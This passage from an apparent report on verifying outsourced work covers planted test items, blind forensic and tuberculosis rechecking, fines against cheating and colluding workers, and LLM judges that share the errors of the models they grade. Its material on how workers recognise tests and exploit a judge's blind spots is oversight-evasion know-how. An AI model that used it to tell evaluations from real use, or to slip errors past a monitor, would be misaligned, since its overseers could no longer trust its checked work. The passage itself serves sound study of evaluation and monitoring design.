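A worker may also claim to have lost a sampled output. The requester has to count any lost output as a defect, since otherwise the worker could claim to have lost every invented output in the sample.

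### Planting items with known answers

A requester can mix in tasks with known answers and check those answers instead of sampling real outputs. Different fields call these planted tasks ringers, sentinels or gold questions. They are useful when one answer is nearly always right, like the null result in SETI@home. *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Mironov, 2001) addresses paid participants who claim credit for work they never did.

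Szajda, Lawson and Owen, in *Hardening Functions for Large-Scale Distributed Computations*, explain how ringers work in a search for an encryption key. Each worker tries one portion of the possible keys. The right key is almost certainly in another worker's portion, so a lazy worker can report "not found" with little risk. To prevent this, the requester picks a few random keys from the worker's own portion, computes their outputs, and gives the worker a list containing those outputs and the real target. The worker must return every key that produces an output on the list. The outputs look alike, and a worker who doesn't know how many of them have keys in this portion can't be sure of finding them all without trying every key.

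Planted items save the judge's time, because the requester already knows the answers and can reuse the items with many workers. But workers spend time on tasks whose results nobody needs, and the check fails if they can tell which tasks are planted. Sampling real outputs avoids the second problem, because there are no planted tasks to recognise and the worker has committed to every output before the sample is drawn.

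Szajda and colleagues warn that ringers which seem hidden in theory can be obvious in practice. In one version of the key search, the worker has only the encrypted text and must report any key that turns it into something readable. To plant a ringer, the requester would have to find another key that also produces readable text, which may take more computation than assigning the whole job twice. They also consider a search for short routes through a set of cities. If the requester asks for routes of certain exact lengths, the worker can identify the ringers from the list of lengths. If the requester asks for the ten best routes, a ringer may not make the top ten, so its absence doesn't show that the worker skipped anything. Asking for every route below a cutoff keeps the ringers hidden, though workers may return more routes than the requester wants. To obtain good ringers, they suggest giving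 a small share of the tasks to two workers each and planting the best results on which both agree.

Planted questions are less likely to expose invented answers if the worker can recognise them. Suppose the requester plants 59 questions and the worker invents 5% of their answers. If the worker can't tell which questions are planted, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them gets an invented answer. If the worker recognises half of them and answers those properly, only about 30 can still reveal an invented answer, and the chance falls to about 78%.

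| Planted items that the worker recognises | Detection of a 5% defect rate with 59 planted | Number needed for 95% detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95% | 59 |
| 5% | 94% | 62 |
| 25% | 90% | 79 |
| 50% | 78% | 119 |
| 90% | 26% | 598 |
| All | 0% | No number is enough |

The requester can't see this loss in the results, since a recognised question comes back with a good answer like any other.

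### How often people recognise a test

Forensic laboratories have measured recognition rates. They routinely give analysts proficiency tests, in which someone else knows the right answer, but the analysts usually know they are being tested. CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, cites a 2014 survey in which 98% of forensic laboratories ran some kind of proficiency test but only 10% ran blind ones.

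The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence for the city's police, began adding fake cases to its analysts' work in 2015. Hund, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, report that the center's quality staff had submitted 973 blind samples by 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognised 51 as tests, or nearly 6% of those completed. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* reports that toxicologists recognised fewer than 5% of 317 blood samples and fingerprint examiners recognised four of 141. Rates this low barely weaken a check, as the table above shows.

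This took a lot of work. The quality staff buy blood with known alcohol levels, invent a suspect, reserve a real police case number and submit the request under the name of an officer who has agreed to help. The blood tubes then go through the police property room like any other evidence. For the firearms section, the staff fire bullets into materials other than the usual water tank, once into a cow's liver, because bullets from the tank look too clean. To make a mobile phone convincing, they have acquaintances call and text it for a while.

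Analysts identified tests by details that the staff hadn't thought about. Toxicologists spotted forms because the handwriting was neater than a police officer's, so the staff now write with their other hand. One analyst picked out several samples at once because they sat in the same rack with nearly consecutive case numbers. An examiner recognised a gun that "smelled familiar". Another suspected the fingerprints on a tool because "no one holds a crowbar like this." The staff learned of these mistakes because the laboratory's director offers a $10 gift card to anyone who correctly reports a test, and collects a dollar for a wrong guess.

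Keeping a test hidden can require telling more people about it. After the mistake with the rack, the employees who load the tubes had to know which samples were fake so that they could put only one in each rack. The fingerprint supervisor also gets a list, so that no examiner is given two fake cases that lead to the same person.

The recognition rates are probably underestimates, because they include only the tests that analysts reported, and a gift card is a small reward for paying attention. A worker who profits from recognising tests would look harder for them and not report them. Wang and colleagues try to remove all the clues by designing their network so that the computers running a language model can't tell a verification request from a customer's.

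None of the Houston tests in these three departments produced a wrong result, but the samples are too small to show that all three are equally reliable. With no errors in 381 toxicology tests, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is about 0.8%. Firearms examiners had completed only 25 tests, so their limit is 11%.

### What to hide from the judge

Hiding each author's identity from the judge prevents favouritism. A judge who knows who wrote an answer may skim the work of someone with a good record, or be stricter with someone who has failed before. Removing names helps, and so does shuffling the answers, because five in a row with the same layout could reveal that they came from one worker.

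Hiding the *earlier result* from a second judge keeps the second opinion independent. A second judge who knows the first one's decision may go along with it in doubtful cases, and their agreement is then weak evidence that either is right. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) introduced blind verification in its firearms section for cases that two analysts examine, so that the second doesn't know what the first found.

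Blinding the judge to the *expected outcome* addresses people's tendency to see what they expect. A judge who has heard that the requester suspects a certain batch may count a borderline answer as a defect, while one who knows that the requester needs the work by Friday may let it pass. In 2016, a group of scientific advisers to the US president recommended that in studies of forensic accuracy, neither the examiner nor anyone the examiner deals with should know the right answer. Otherwise, a colleague could accidentally reveal it.

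In ordinary casework, it is hard to hide information that could give analysts expectations about the result. According to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, Houston's analysts could generally see the type of offence and the names of the complainant and any suspect, because commercial laboratory software isn't designed to hide those fields. Police officers also write notes on the packaging, and repackaging everything would take too much time and money. Instead, case managers act as intermediaries between investigators and analysts, and since an online form was introduced in 2019, investigators no longer see which analyst has the case.

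The term "double-blind" has a different meaning in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), which describes a Google DeepMind pilot. Outside organisations, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute, test a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a secure computing environment. The evaluators can't see the model's weights, the numbers that define it, and Google can't see the test prompts. This protects Google's property and stops the prompts from leaking into later training, which would make future scores meaningless. Hiding the prompts from Google resembles hiding planted items from a worker, but the evaluators know whose model they are testing, so the judge isn't blind to the author. The environment belongs to Google's own cloud service, so the evaluators need cryptographic evidence that their prompts stay private.

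### Rechecking tuberculosis slides

Tuberculosis laboratories routinely use blind random checks. In many poorer countries, a technician diagnoses tuberculosis by staining a smear of the patient's sputum and looking for the bacteria under a microscope. An infectious patient may go untreated if the technician misses the bacteria, and a healthy person may take months of unnecessary medicine if the technician reports bacteria that aren't there.

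*Impact of randomized blinded rechecking program* (Nsawotebba, Ibanda and colleagues, 2023) describes how the present method developed. Older guidelines had a single controller recheck every positive slide and 10% of the negative ones, which was laborious and revealed little about individual laboratories. In 2002 an international working group recommended random samples sized for each laboratory instead. Reference laboratories can also send out prepared slides, but technicians know these are a test, whereas rechecking routine slides shows how technicians normally work.

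In Uganda, the standard sample is 40 slides per laboratory per year. Every quarter a district supervisor visits and selects ten from the laboratory's register rather than the slide box, picking the first at random and the others at regular intervals. Regular intervals are less risky here than in the earlier example because the technicians have already read the slides and recorded their results. The register acts as the commitment, and the supervisor will notice if a selected slide is missing from the box.

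The first controller, who works in the district, receives only the slides and their numbers. The supervisor then sends all the slides and both sets of results to a second controller at the national reference laboratory, who re-examines the slides on which the technician and the first controller disagreed. The second controller's reading is final. Only the first controller is blind, since the second sees both earlier results. Nobody re-examines a slide that the technician and the first controller both got wrong.

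In the Sughd region of Tajikistan, the final reading is blind too. According to *External Quality Assessment of Sputum Smear Microscopy in Tuberculosis Laboratories in Sughd* (Chang, Luelmo and colleagues, 2016), a second checker rereads each disputed slide without knowing the earlier results, and the majority result of the three readings stands. This better protects against the second checker deferring to the first, although a checker who receives only disputed slides could still guess that they are difficult. The selection is weaker than Uganda's in one respect, because laboratory staff deliver their own stored slides to the coordinator who draws the sample, and a doubtful slide could go missing before the draw.

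Ethiopia adjusts the sample to the laboratory. Melese, Jerene and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralization of Acid Fast Bacilli(AFB) External Quality Assurance Using Blind Rechecking*, give the number of slides that each laboratory must have rechecked per year:

| Negative slides per year | 2.5–4.9% positive | 5.0–7.49% positive | 7.5–9.9% positive | 10–14.9% positive | 15% or more positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
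| 301–500 | 243 | 154 | 114 | 89 | 62 |
| 501–1,000 | 318 | 180 | 128 | 96 | 66 |
| Over 1,000 | 456 | 216 | 144 | 104 | 69 |

The sample is larger where positive slides are rarer because missed positives, the most important defect, are then a smaller share of the slides reported as negative. The table is designed to catch laboratories that find only 80% of true positives. If such a laboratory examines 2,000 slides and reports 5% of them, or 100, as positive, there were 125 true positives, and the 25 it missed are among its 1,900 negative slides, a defect rate of 1.3%. If it reports 15%, or 300, as positive, it missed 75 among 1,700 negative slides, or 4.4%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one missed positive, the formula from the last section gives 227 and 67 checks, close to the 216 and 69 in the table's bottom row.

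The number of slides in the lot matters much less, except in the first column, where the sample would be half or more of a small laboratory's negative slides. Uganda's fixed sample of 40 slides is a weaker test where few slides are positive. It would include at least one missed positive about 78% of the time in the laboratory with 15% positive slides, but only about 40% of the time in the one with 5%.

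A stricter standard would require many more checks. Melese and colleagues found that Ethiopian laboratories already detected about 95% of positives, and they warn that basing the sample on that figure could overload the controllers. For a laboratory with 5% positive slides, the number of checks calculated above would rise from 227 to about 1,080. The controllers mostly read slides in their spare time, for $5 per 20 slides in the Oromia region and $2 in Amhara.

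The Ethiopian programme grew from four checking centres to 82, and the centres reread 248,832 slides between April 2012 and June 2014. In the laboratories that joined first, false negatives fell from 7.6% to 1.6% by early 2014. They rose to 5.2% in the next quarter, which the paper's summary leaves out. Newly assigned technicians with little training may be part of the reason. Disagreements can also arise through no fault of the technician, because the stain on a slide can fade before the controller sees it. When controllers suspect this, they restain the slide and read it with the laboratory's own microscope.

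Uganda has the longer record. Between 2008 and 2017, the programme grew from 660 laboratories to 1,405, and controllers rechecked 278,977 slides. Nsawotebba and colleagues followed the original 660 laboratories through all ten years:

| | 2008 | 2011 | 2014 | 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive results that were wrong | 12.8% | 8.5% | 8.2% | 8.6% |
| Negative results that were wrong | 2.9% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
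| Share of true positives found | 89.0% | 91.7% | 94.7% | 95.0% |
| Share of true negatives passed | 96.6% | 98.1% | 98.2% | 98.7% |

These percentages can't be compared directly with Ethiopia's because the Ugandan researchers divide missed positives by the number of negative results, while Melese and colleagues divide them by the much smaller number of positive results. Ethiopia's 7.6% would be about 0.5% if calculated the Ugandan way.

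Missed positives fell steadily. Wrong positives fell mainly in the first three years and were back up to 10.2% in 2016. The decline in the most serious wrong positives, where the technician reported plenty of bacteria and the controller found none, was not statistically significant. The laboratories also received better microscopes, refresher training and more qualified staff in those years, and there was no comparison group without rechecking, so the figures can't show how much of the improvement came from the checks.

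## How workers respond to being checked

The sample sizes so far depend on how many outputs are bad, which the worker partly controls. A requester can deter lazy workers by making honest work more profitable than cheating. Malicious workers may be willing to do some honest work or lose some money to get a wrong result accepted.

### The fine that deters a lazy worker

Belenkiy and colleagues calculate how large a fine has to be. The requester pays a reward r for each job and checks a wrong answer with probability c. If the check exposes it, the worker loses the reward and pays a fine f. A lazy worker has some cheap method that gives the right answer with probability ε, so on any one job the requester catches them with probability

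p = c(1 − ε)

The worker's average income per job is r(1 − p) − fp, which is zero or less when

f/r ≥ (1 − p)/p

Any method less accurate than ε then loses money. Workers who care only about money will either reach that accuracy or turn down the job.

Suppose the requester checks 5% of the jobs and demands 90% accuracy. Then p is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005, and the fine has to be 0.995/0.005, or 199 times the reward. If an answer pays one cent, the fine is $1.99, which most people could afford. If a job pays $10, the fine is $1,990.

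| Share of jobs checked | Fine if the cheap method is never right | Fine if it is right 90% of the time | Fine if it is right 99% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 19 × reward | 199 × reward | 1,999 × reward |
| 20% | 4 × reward | 49 × reward | 499 × reward |
| 100% | None | 9 × reward | 99 × reward |

In the bottom row, the requester checks everything but still needs a fine, because a worker whose guesses are right 90% of the time earns nine rewards for every mistake.

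Belenkiy and colleagues can't know what honest work costs each worker, so they set the fine high enough for any cost. Fernández Anta and Georgiou, in *Designing Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing*, include the cost and assume that a cheat never guesses right. If the requester pays for every answer except those that fail a check, the share of jobs to check must exceed

cost / (reward + fine)

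If an answer pays $1 and costs the worker 50 cents in electricity and time, a requester who can't impose fines has to check more than half the answers to make honest work pay better than cheating. With a $9 fine, checking more than 5% is enough.

One analysis assumes that volunteers lose nothing by doing the work, so even a tiny chance of a check is enough to deter cheating. This seems too optimistic, because some of SETI@home's unpaid volunteers skipped the computation to climb the ranking faster.

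### Answers that are easy to guess

In the bank's coin problem, suppose 99.9% of the coins are valid. A worker who always answers "valid" is wrong once in 1,000 jobs, and a requester who checks 5% of jobs catches the worker once in 20,000. The fine would have to be 19,999 times the reward to cancel out what the worker earns on the other jobs.

Belenkiy and colleagues avoid this by having the worker send a hash of all the intermediate results with the answer, much as in the protocol from Andersen's notes. Knowing that most coins are valid doesn't help a worker produce the right hash, so a fine of 1/c times the reward is enough, however predictable the answers are. With 5% checks, that is 20 times the reward.

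The method assumes that nobody can get the same intermediate results with less work. It also requires two honest computers to produce identical intermediate results, but the protein-folding project showed that they may not.

For some searches, a simpler solution is to pay only for finds. Sarmenta's *Volunteer Computing* (2001) gives the example of distributed.net, a code-breaking project that gave the prize money to the volunteer who found the key. Someone who doesn't search can't find the key, so pretending to search earns nothing. This doesn't help with the 10,000 questions in the running example, because every one needs an answer.

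### When the judge misses defects

Belenkiy and colleagues assume that a check always exposes a wrong answer. Their formula is easy to extend to a judge who flags only some of the defects. The share that the judge flags is the judge's *sensitivity*, and the chance of catching a lazy worker on one job becomes

p = c × (1 − ε) × sensitivity

When 5% of the work is checked and accuracy is 90%, the necessary fine is 199 times the reward if the judge has 100% sensitivity, 249 times at 80% sensitivity, and 399 times at 50%.

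This formula must use the judge's sensitivity to the defects that a cheat would choose to produce. If a judge catches most factual errors but never catches invented references, a worker who finds this out can invent every reference. No fine will deter the worker, because the judge will never flag them.

Large fines also hurt honest workers. If the ordered model gets 1% of the questions wrong and the requester checks 5% of the answers, an honest worker pays the fine on one answer in 2,000. A fine of 199 times the reward then costs them an average of 10% of their pay, and the requester would have to offer more to keep them. Comparing hashes of the intermediate steps avoids this, because a faithful rerun repeats the model's mistakes, but the comparison doesn't test whether the answers are correct.

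### Why malicious workers are harder to deter

Suppose the requester checks 5% of the answers, an invented answer is never right by luck, and the fine is 19 times the reward. For every 20 answers a worker invents, they collect 19 rewards and pay one fine on average, so they break even. A lazy worker therefore has nothing to gain by cheating, but a malicious worker can keep inventing answers indefinitely. The requester accepts 95% of those inventions.

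Belenkiy and colleagues allow for this by raising the fine to d/p times the reward, where the requester chooses d. A worker who has to avoid going into debt can then return bad answers at most 1/(p + d) of the time. The fine that only just deters lazy workers corresponds to d = 1 − p, which would allow every answer to be bad. With 5% checks and d = 5, the fine is 100 times the reward, and a malicious worker can still return bad answers about 20% of the time if they do enough honest work to cover the fines.

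Fines are even less useful against a worker who needs to get only one particular wrong answer through. A 5% check will miss that answer 95% of the time. The worker can do everything else properly and might accept the occasional fine.

### Excluding workers who fail a check

Sarmenta's thesis calculates how well it works to discard a caught worker's results and bar the worker from the project. Let f now be the share of workers who are saboteurs, q the chance of a check on each task, n the number of tasks per worker and s the share of results that a saboteur falsifies. A saboteur survives all n tasks with probability (1 − qs)^n. The share of bad results in the accepted work is then

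sf(1 − qs)^n / [(1 − f) + f(1 − qs)^n]

In the running example, suppose four of the 20 workers are saboteurs and the requester checks each answer with 1% probability, or about five answers per worker.

| Answers that each saboteur falsifies | Chance that a saboteur survives | Bad answers in the accepted work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 95% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 78% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 37% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 8% | 1.0% |
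| 100% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Saboteurs who falsify everything rarely survive, and those who falsify very little do little damage. The worst case is in between, and Sarmenta shows that it always stays below

(1/(qne)) × (f/(1 − f))

where e is about 2.718. Here the limit is 0.25/13.6, or 1.8%. Without any checks, saboteurs who falsified everything would make 20% of the answers bad. The limit halves when each worker does twice as many tasks at the same checking rate, so it helps to give workers long jobs.

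These figures assume that honest workers never make mistakes. If they get 1% of answers wrong, five checks would exclude about one in 20 of them. Sarmenta notes that a power fluctuation or software glitch can spoil an honest worker's result, and gives this as one reason not to make every exclusion permanent.

The other reason is that barred workers may be able to open new accounts, as they could on SETI@home. If saboteurs do l tasks under each name and then return under another, the limit on the error rate rises to about f/(ql). In the example, saboteurs who plan to do all 500 tasks under one name, and immediately return under another if the requester catches them, could make up to 4% of the accepted answers bad. If they change names every 100 tasks, the limit is 20%, which is no better than not checking. Changing names after every task makes the checks practically useless.

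The requester can make new names harder to get by asking for a verified address or making newcomers wait, though this also puts off honest volunteers. Sarmenta suggests still sending tasks to workers who have failed a check but secretly ignoring their results, so they won't know that they need a new name.

### Voting and credibility

Voting doesn't depend on names in the same way, and it works very well when bad workers are rare. If 1% of the results are bad and the requester accepts the first answer that two workers give, about 0.03% of the accepted answers are wrong, even if all the bad results for a task agree. If 20% of the results are bad, 10.4% of the accepted answers are wrong, and more than 1% are wrong even if the requester waits for six matching answers. Sarmenta therefore prefers checks to voting when more than about 5% of the workers are saboteurs and an error rate of around 1%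 is acceptable.

Checking and exclusion also make voting more effective. If they reduce the share of bad results tenfold, the error rate of two-vote voting falls about a hundredfold. But when Sarmenta simulated saboteurs who returned under new names, the combination did worse than expected, and he couldn't explain why.

His solution was to give each result a *credibility*, an estimate of the probability that it is correct. A new worker's results start at 1 − f, where f is the fraction of workers who may be saboteurs. If f is 20%, they start at 80%. If excluded workers can return, the credibility after k passed checks is 1 − f/k, so six passed checks raise it to 96.7%.

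Agreement between workers raises credibility further. If two such workers each do the task, the chance that both are right is 0.967², or 0.934, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.033², or 0.0011. In the worst case, wrong answers always match, so these are the only two ways the workers can agree. The credibility of a result they agree on is then 0.934/(0.934 + 0.0011), or about 99.9%. A worker who has passed 200 checks reaches 99.9% without anyone else's agreement. The requester sets a threshold and keeps giving the task to more workers until some answer reaches it.

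Sarmenta tested this in a simulation with 200 workers and ten batches of 10,000 tasks, repeating each setting 100 times. The tasks contained no real computation. The program picked some workers as saboteurs and made each one falsify results at a constant rate, independently of the others. The table shows how much longer the work takes if 20% of the workers are saboteurs and no more than one accepted result in a million may be wrong.

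| Method | Time compared with no protection |
| --- | --- |
| Majority voting | Over 32 times |
| Voting until one answer leads by a set margin | 16 times |
| Credibility, with caught workers barred until the next batch | About 3 times |
| Credibility, with caught workers returning at once | About 3.5 times |
| The same, with votes also counting as checks | Just over 2.5 times |

The figure for majority voting is an extrapolation, but the advantage of credibility is too large for this to matter much. In every simulation, the average error rate stayed below the limit Sarmenta set.

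A real saboteur could be cleverer than the simulated ones, working honestly until they had earned high credibility and then starting to cheat. In later batches of the simulations, saboteurs who stayed for more than about 120 tasks did noticeably more damage, though still within the limit, and Sarmenta suspected that they were using credibility from earlier batches. He suggested counting only a worker's most recent checks, or checking more often towards the end of a batch, but he didn't test either idea.

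### Workers who collude

Another weakness of voting is that lazy workers can cheat together without talking to each other. If everyone expects the others to answer "valid", anyone who checks the coin does extra work for the same pay. Belenkiy and colleagues propose a bounty for workers who give the right answer when somebody else gives a wrong one. If the reward is r and guesses are right with probability ε, the bounty has to be at least r/(1 − ε), which is ten times the reward when guesses are right 90% of the time.

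Fernández Anta and Georgiou show that paying only the workers in the majority can backfire when all the cheats return the same wrong answer, because an honest worker among cheats then goes unpaid. In their example without fines, an answer pays $1 and costs the worker 50 cents to produce, and the requester would have to check more than 75% of the tasks to rule out everyone cheating. Paying everyone whose answer isn't checked lowers that threshold to 50%. When the requester can choose how many workers to put on a task, the best number in their model is often one.

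Deliberate collusion is harder to detect. If 20% of the workers collude as a group and the requester assigns each task to two workers at random, both will be colluders 4% of the time, and they can agree on any answer. They can also disagree on purpose, which forces the requester to redo the task while only one of them risks a fine.

In *VIAF*, Wang and Wei designed a defence against colluding workers in MapReduce, a common method of splitting a large computation among many computers. They assume that colluders ask each other whether they have the same task and falsify the result only if they do, so comparing results never exposes them. A trusted computer therefore rechecks a random share of the results on which two workers agree. The system holds back each worker's results until that worker has passed a set number of these checks. If a pair fails one, the system bars both workers and has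 all their tasks done again.

A colluder who falsifies a tenth of the agreed results has less than a 5% chance of passing 29 checks. After releasing a worker's results, the system resets their count of passed checks to zero, so nobody can build up trust early and use it to cheat later. The disadvantage is that good results are delayed too.

Random rechecks would still work with language models, whose varied wording makes voting difficult, because a false answer remains false when colluding workers agree on it.

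### Workers who cannot be fined

A requester can't collect a fine from an anonymous stranger, so Belenkiy and colleagues propose taking the money in advance. The requester gives a job only to workers who have enough credit to pay the fine or who have put down a deposit. This also makes new names expensive, since each one needs its own deposit. However, a deposit of 199 times the reward would keep out many honest people, which is why Belenkiy and colleagues try so hard to reduce the ratio.

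Paying late achieves much of the same effect, and the incentive model extends to it easily. Suppose each of a worker's 500 answers pays r and costs them w to produce. The requester waits for all 500, checks one at random, and pays for everything if it is sound and for nothing if it is bad. A worker who invents k answers does 500 − k honest ones and gets paid with probability (500 − k)/500, so their average profit is

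(500 − k) × (r − w)

Every invented answer lowers the worker's profit, as long as honest work pays at all. This single check would detect 25 invented answers only 5% of the time, but the worker has no financial reason to invent any. The worker's identity also doesn't matter, because the requester already holds the money.

The calculation assumes that the judge recognises every invented answer and that honest workers make no mistakes. With a 1% error rate, one honest worker in 100 would lose the pay for the entire job. Workers also have to trust the requester, who could falsely claim that an answer was bad and keep the other 499 for free. Late payment doesn't deter a malicious worker who doesn't care about the money.

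For volunteers, who have no pay to lose, Belenkiy and colleagues suggest punishing cheats by deducting points from a public ranking or giving them less of some service, such as storage space. AuspexAI plans to have neither pay nor rankings. This removes the usual reasons to be lazy, but it leaves the organisers with little to take away from a malicious volunteer except their place in the project.

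Reputation is the other common substitute for a fine. *Achieving Reliability and Fairness in Online Task Computing Environments* (Christoforou, 2017) studies a requester who deals with the same workers over many rounds. Some workers are always honest, some are always malicious, and some do whatever pays best. Incentives lead the last group to work honestly, while reputation scores limit the influence of the malicious workers. In Christoforou's model, the requester eventually receives only correct results with very little checking. She supports her assumptions about worker types with an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, but uses simulations to study the trade-off between the requester's costs and the time it takes to reach consistently correct results.

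### From models to paid networks

Theorems about fines describe workers who know the chance of a check and calculate their profits correctly. Real people may overestimate a small risk or ignore it, so the necessary fine could be much lower or higher than the formula gives.

Networks that pay people to run language models would be a good place to study how workers respond to being checked. On one such network, Gaia, more than 1,000 computers may offer the same model. In *Trust, but Verify*, Yuan, Snewin and colleagues (2025) propose that approved validators send these computers random questions throughout each 12-hour period and flag any whose answers differ from the rest. Operators with a clean record over ten periods would receive the regular reward. A flagged operator could be suspended for several periods, and a malicious one could lose their cryptocurrency deposit.

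Some of the researchers work for the Gaia Foundation or for Eigen Labs, whose technology the proposal uses. The researchers used computers they had set up themselves to test whether the answers reveal which model or reference material a computer is using. They left the detailed penalties to the network and did not measure whether the threat of losing a deposit makes operators more honest.

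## The judge: independence and error

Most of the calculations so far assume that the judge flags every defect and passes every sound answer. Real judges miss some defects and flag some sound answers, and some judges have a reason to do so. A requester needs a judge who is independent of the worker, and also needs to know how often that judge is wrong.

### What independence means

One kind of independence is having no stake in the outcome. A judge who hopes for future business from the worker has a reason to pass bad answers, and a competitor who would take over a failed contract has a reason to flag good ones. The requester can avoid both problems by choosing a judge with neither interest and paying the same amount whatever the judge finds. Such a judge may still be lazy. If 1% of the answers are defective, a judge who passes everything unread is right 99% of the time, so it makes sense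 to plant a few known defects among the answers and see whether the judge flags them.

A judge can also be independent in the sense of having no contact with the worker, which rules out bribes, threats and hints about what the judge looks for. Blinding prevents most of these problems. But a blinded judge still reads what the worker wrote, and a worker can word outputs to sway the judge. Similarly, a website owner can reword a page to change how an AI search engine uses it. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) traces this effect through a survey of 45 studies.

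Finally, a judge can be independent in the sense that they *do not make the same errors as the worker*. Suppose the worker and the judge both learned history from a book with a wrong date. Even if the judge is honest, unpaid by the worker and perfectly blinded, they will pass every answer that repeats that date.

Independence matters a lot for a judge that answers each question itself and flags the worker's answer if the two differ, because it misses a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Suppose each question has four options and the judge is wrong on 40% of the questions the worker gets wrong. If the judge chose randomly among the three wrong options on those questions, it would match the worker a third of the time and pass 13% of the worker's wrong answers. If its wrong choices match the worker's 60% of the time, it passes 24%. If the judge is the same model as the worker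 and always gives the same answers, it passes all of them.

When the worker and the judge are both language models, shared errors are the hardest of these problems to remove. A requester can change how the judge is paid and can hide names, but developers train their models on much of the same text. Nobody can tell from a model's name or maker which mistakes it shares with another, so a requester can only find out by measuring.

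### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On the first, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the second, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

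Models shared more mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. Pairs of accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. The oddest pair was Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's palmyra-x-v3. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A requester who chose one to judge the other because they came from different companies would have had almost no protection against those mistakes.

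The figures don't show that the models copied one another. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models, so models would agree on wrong answers more often than random choice predicts even without copying. The reason hardly matters to a requester, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the worker passes the wrong answer either way.

Kim and colleagues also used some models as judges, counting an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted mistakes it shared with them. It underrated more accurate models, sometimes marking their right answers as wrong.

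In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges marked written answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. The models also answered multiple-choice versions of the same questions, which gave the researchers a measure of each model's real accuracy and of its similarity to each judge. Their similarity score is

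(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Better models could be both more similar to the judges and more deserving, but the link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

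For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But Qwen2.5-7B's multiple-choice accuracy was only 41%, and Llama-3.1-70B's was 51%. If Qwen2.5-7B's written answers were about as accurate as its multiple-choice ones, the judge passed at least half of the wrong written answers.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models in groups of similar accuracy and found that models in the more capable groups made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These are correlations, and the researchers say they would need a way to make one model less similar to another without making it worse to establish a cause. The models are also old, so the exact rates may have changed.

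A newer test suggests that the problem persists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The test also shows why a panel of judges is a weak remedy. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the correct answer, but voting did not always select it.

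### How false flags change the sample size

Even a judge whose mistakes have nothing to do with the worker's changes the arithmetic of the check. Besides the judge's sensitivity, the requester now needs their *specificity*, the share of sound outputs that they pass. If a share p of the lot is defective, the judge flags a proportion of the defects equal to the sensitivity, and wrongly flags a proportion of the sound outputs equal to 1 − specificity. Altogether,

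flag rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

A judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 5% of the answers in a lot with no defects. In a lot with 5% defects, the same judge flags 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.25%, and slightly more than half of those flags are on sound answers.

Zero tolerance is useless when the judge wrongly flags 5% of sound answers, because the requester would reject nearly everyone. In 59 checks, a worker whose answers are all sound has a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^59) of getting at least one flag, and a worker with 5% defects has a 99.7% chance.

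Instead, the requester has to decide whether the flag rate looks more like 5% or 9.25%, which takes a larger sample. Call the two rates f₀ and f₁. In n checks, the number of flags varies around its average with a standard deviation of √(n × f × (1 − f)). For a 5% chance of a false alarm, the threshold has to be about 1.645 standard deviations above the average for a good lot. For a 5% chance of a miss, it has to be 1.645 standard deviations below the average for a bad one. Setting the two thresholds equal and solving for n gives

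n = [z_α × √(f₀(1 − f₀)) + z_β × √(f₁(1 − f₁))]² / (f₁ − f₀)²

where z_α and z_β are both 1.645 for error rates of 5%. The two square roots are 0.218 and 0.290. Their sum times 1.645 is 0.835, which gives 0.697 when squared. Dividing by 0.0425² gives about 386 checks, compared with 59 for a perfect judge. The requester would expect about 19 flags in a good sample and 36 in a bad one, and would raise an alarm at 27. At ten minutes each, the reading takes 64 hours rather than ten.

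The next table gives the approximate number of checks needed to distinguish a lot with 5% defects from one with none, for judges of different quality. The first row uses zero tolerance, which works when the judge never flags a sound answer.

| Specificity | Checks at 90% sensitivity | Checks at 60% sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 66 | 99 |
| 99% | 146 | 269 |
| 95% | 386 | 843 |
| 90% | 708 | 1,722 |

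A judge who misses one defect in ten but never flags a sound answer needs only seven more checks than a perfect judge. Flagging sound answers adds many more checks than missing defects does. Nearly all the answers are sound, so even a small error rate on them produces as many flags as the real defects do.

False flags increase the number of checks most when the requester wants to detect a small defect rate. Halving that rate nearly quadruples the number of checks, rather than doubling it, because the number depends on the square of the difference between the two flag rates. Detecting a 1% defect rate takes about 7,700 checks with the example judge and 299 with a perfect one, so the example judge would have to read three quarters of the delivery.

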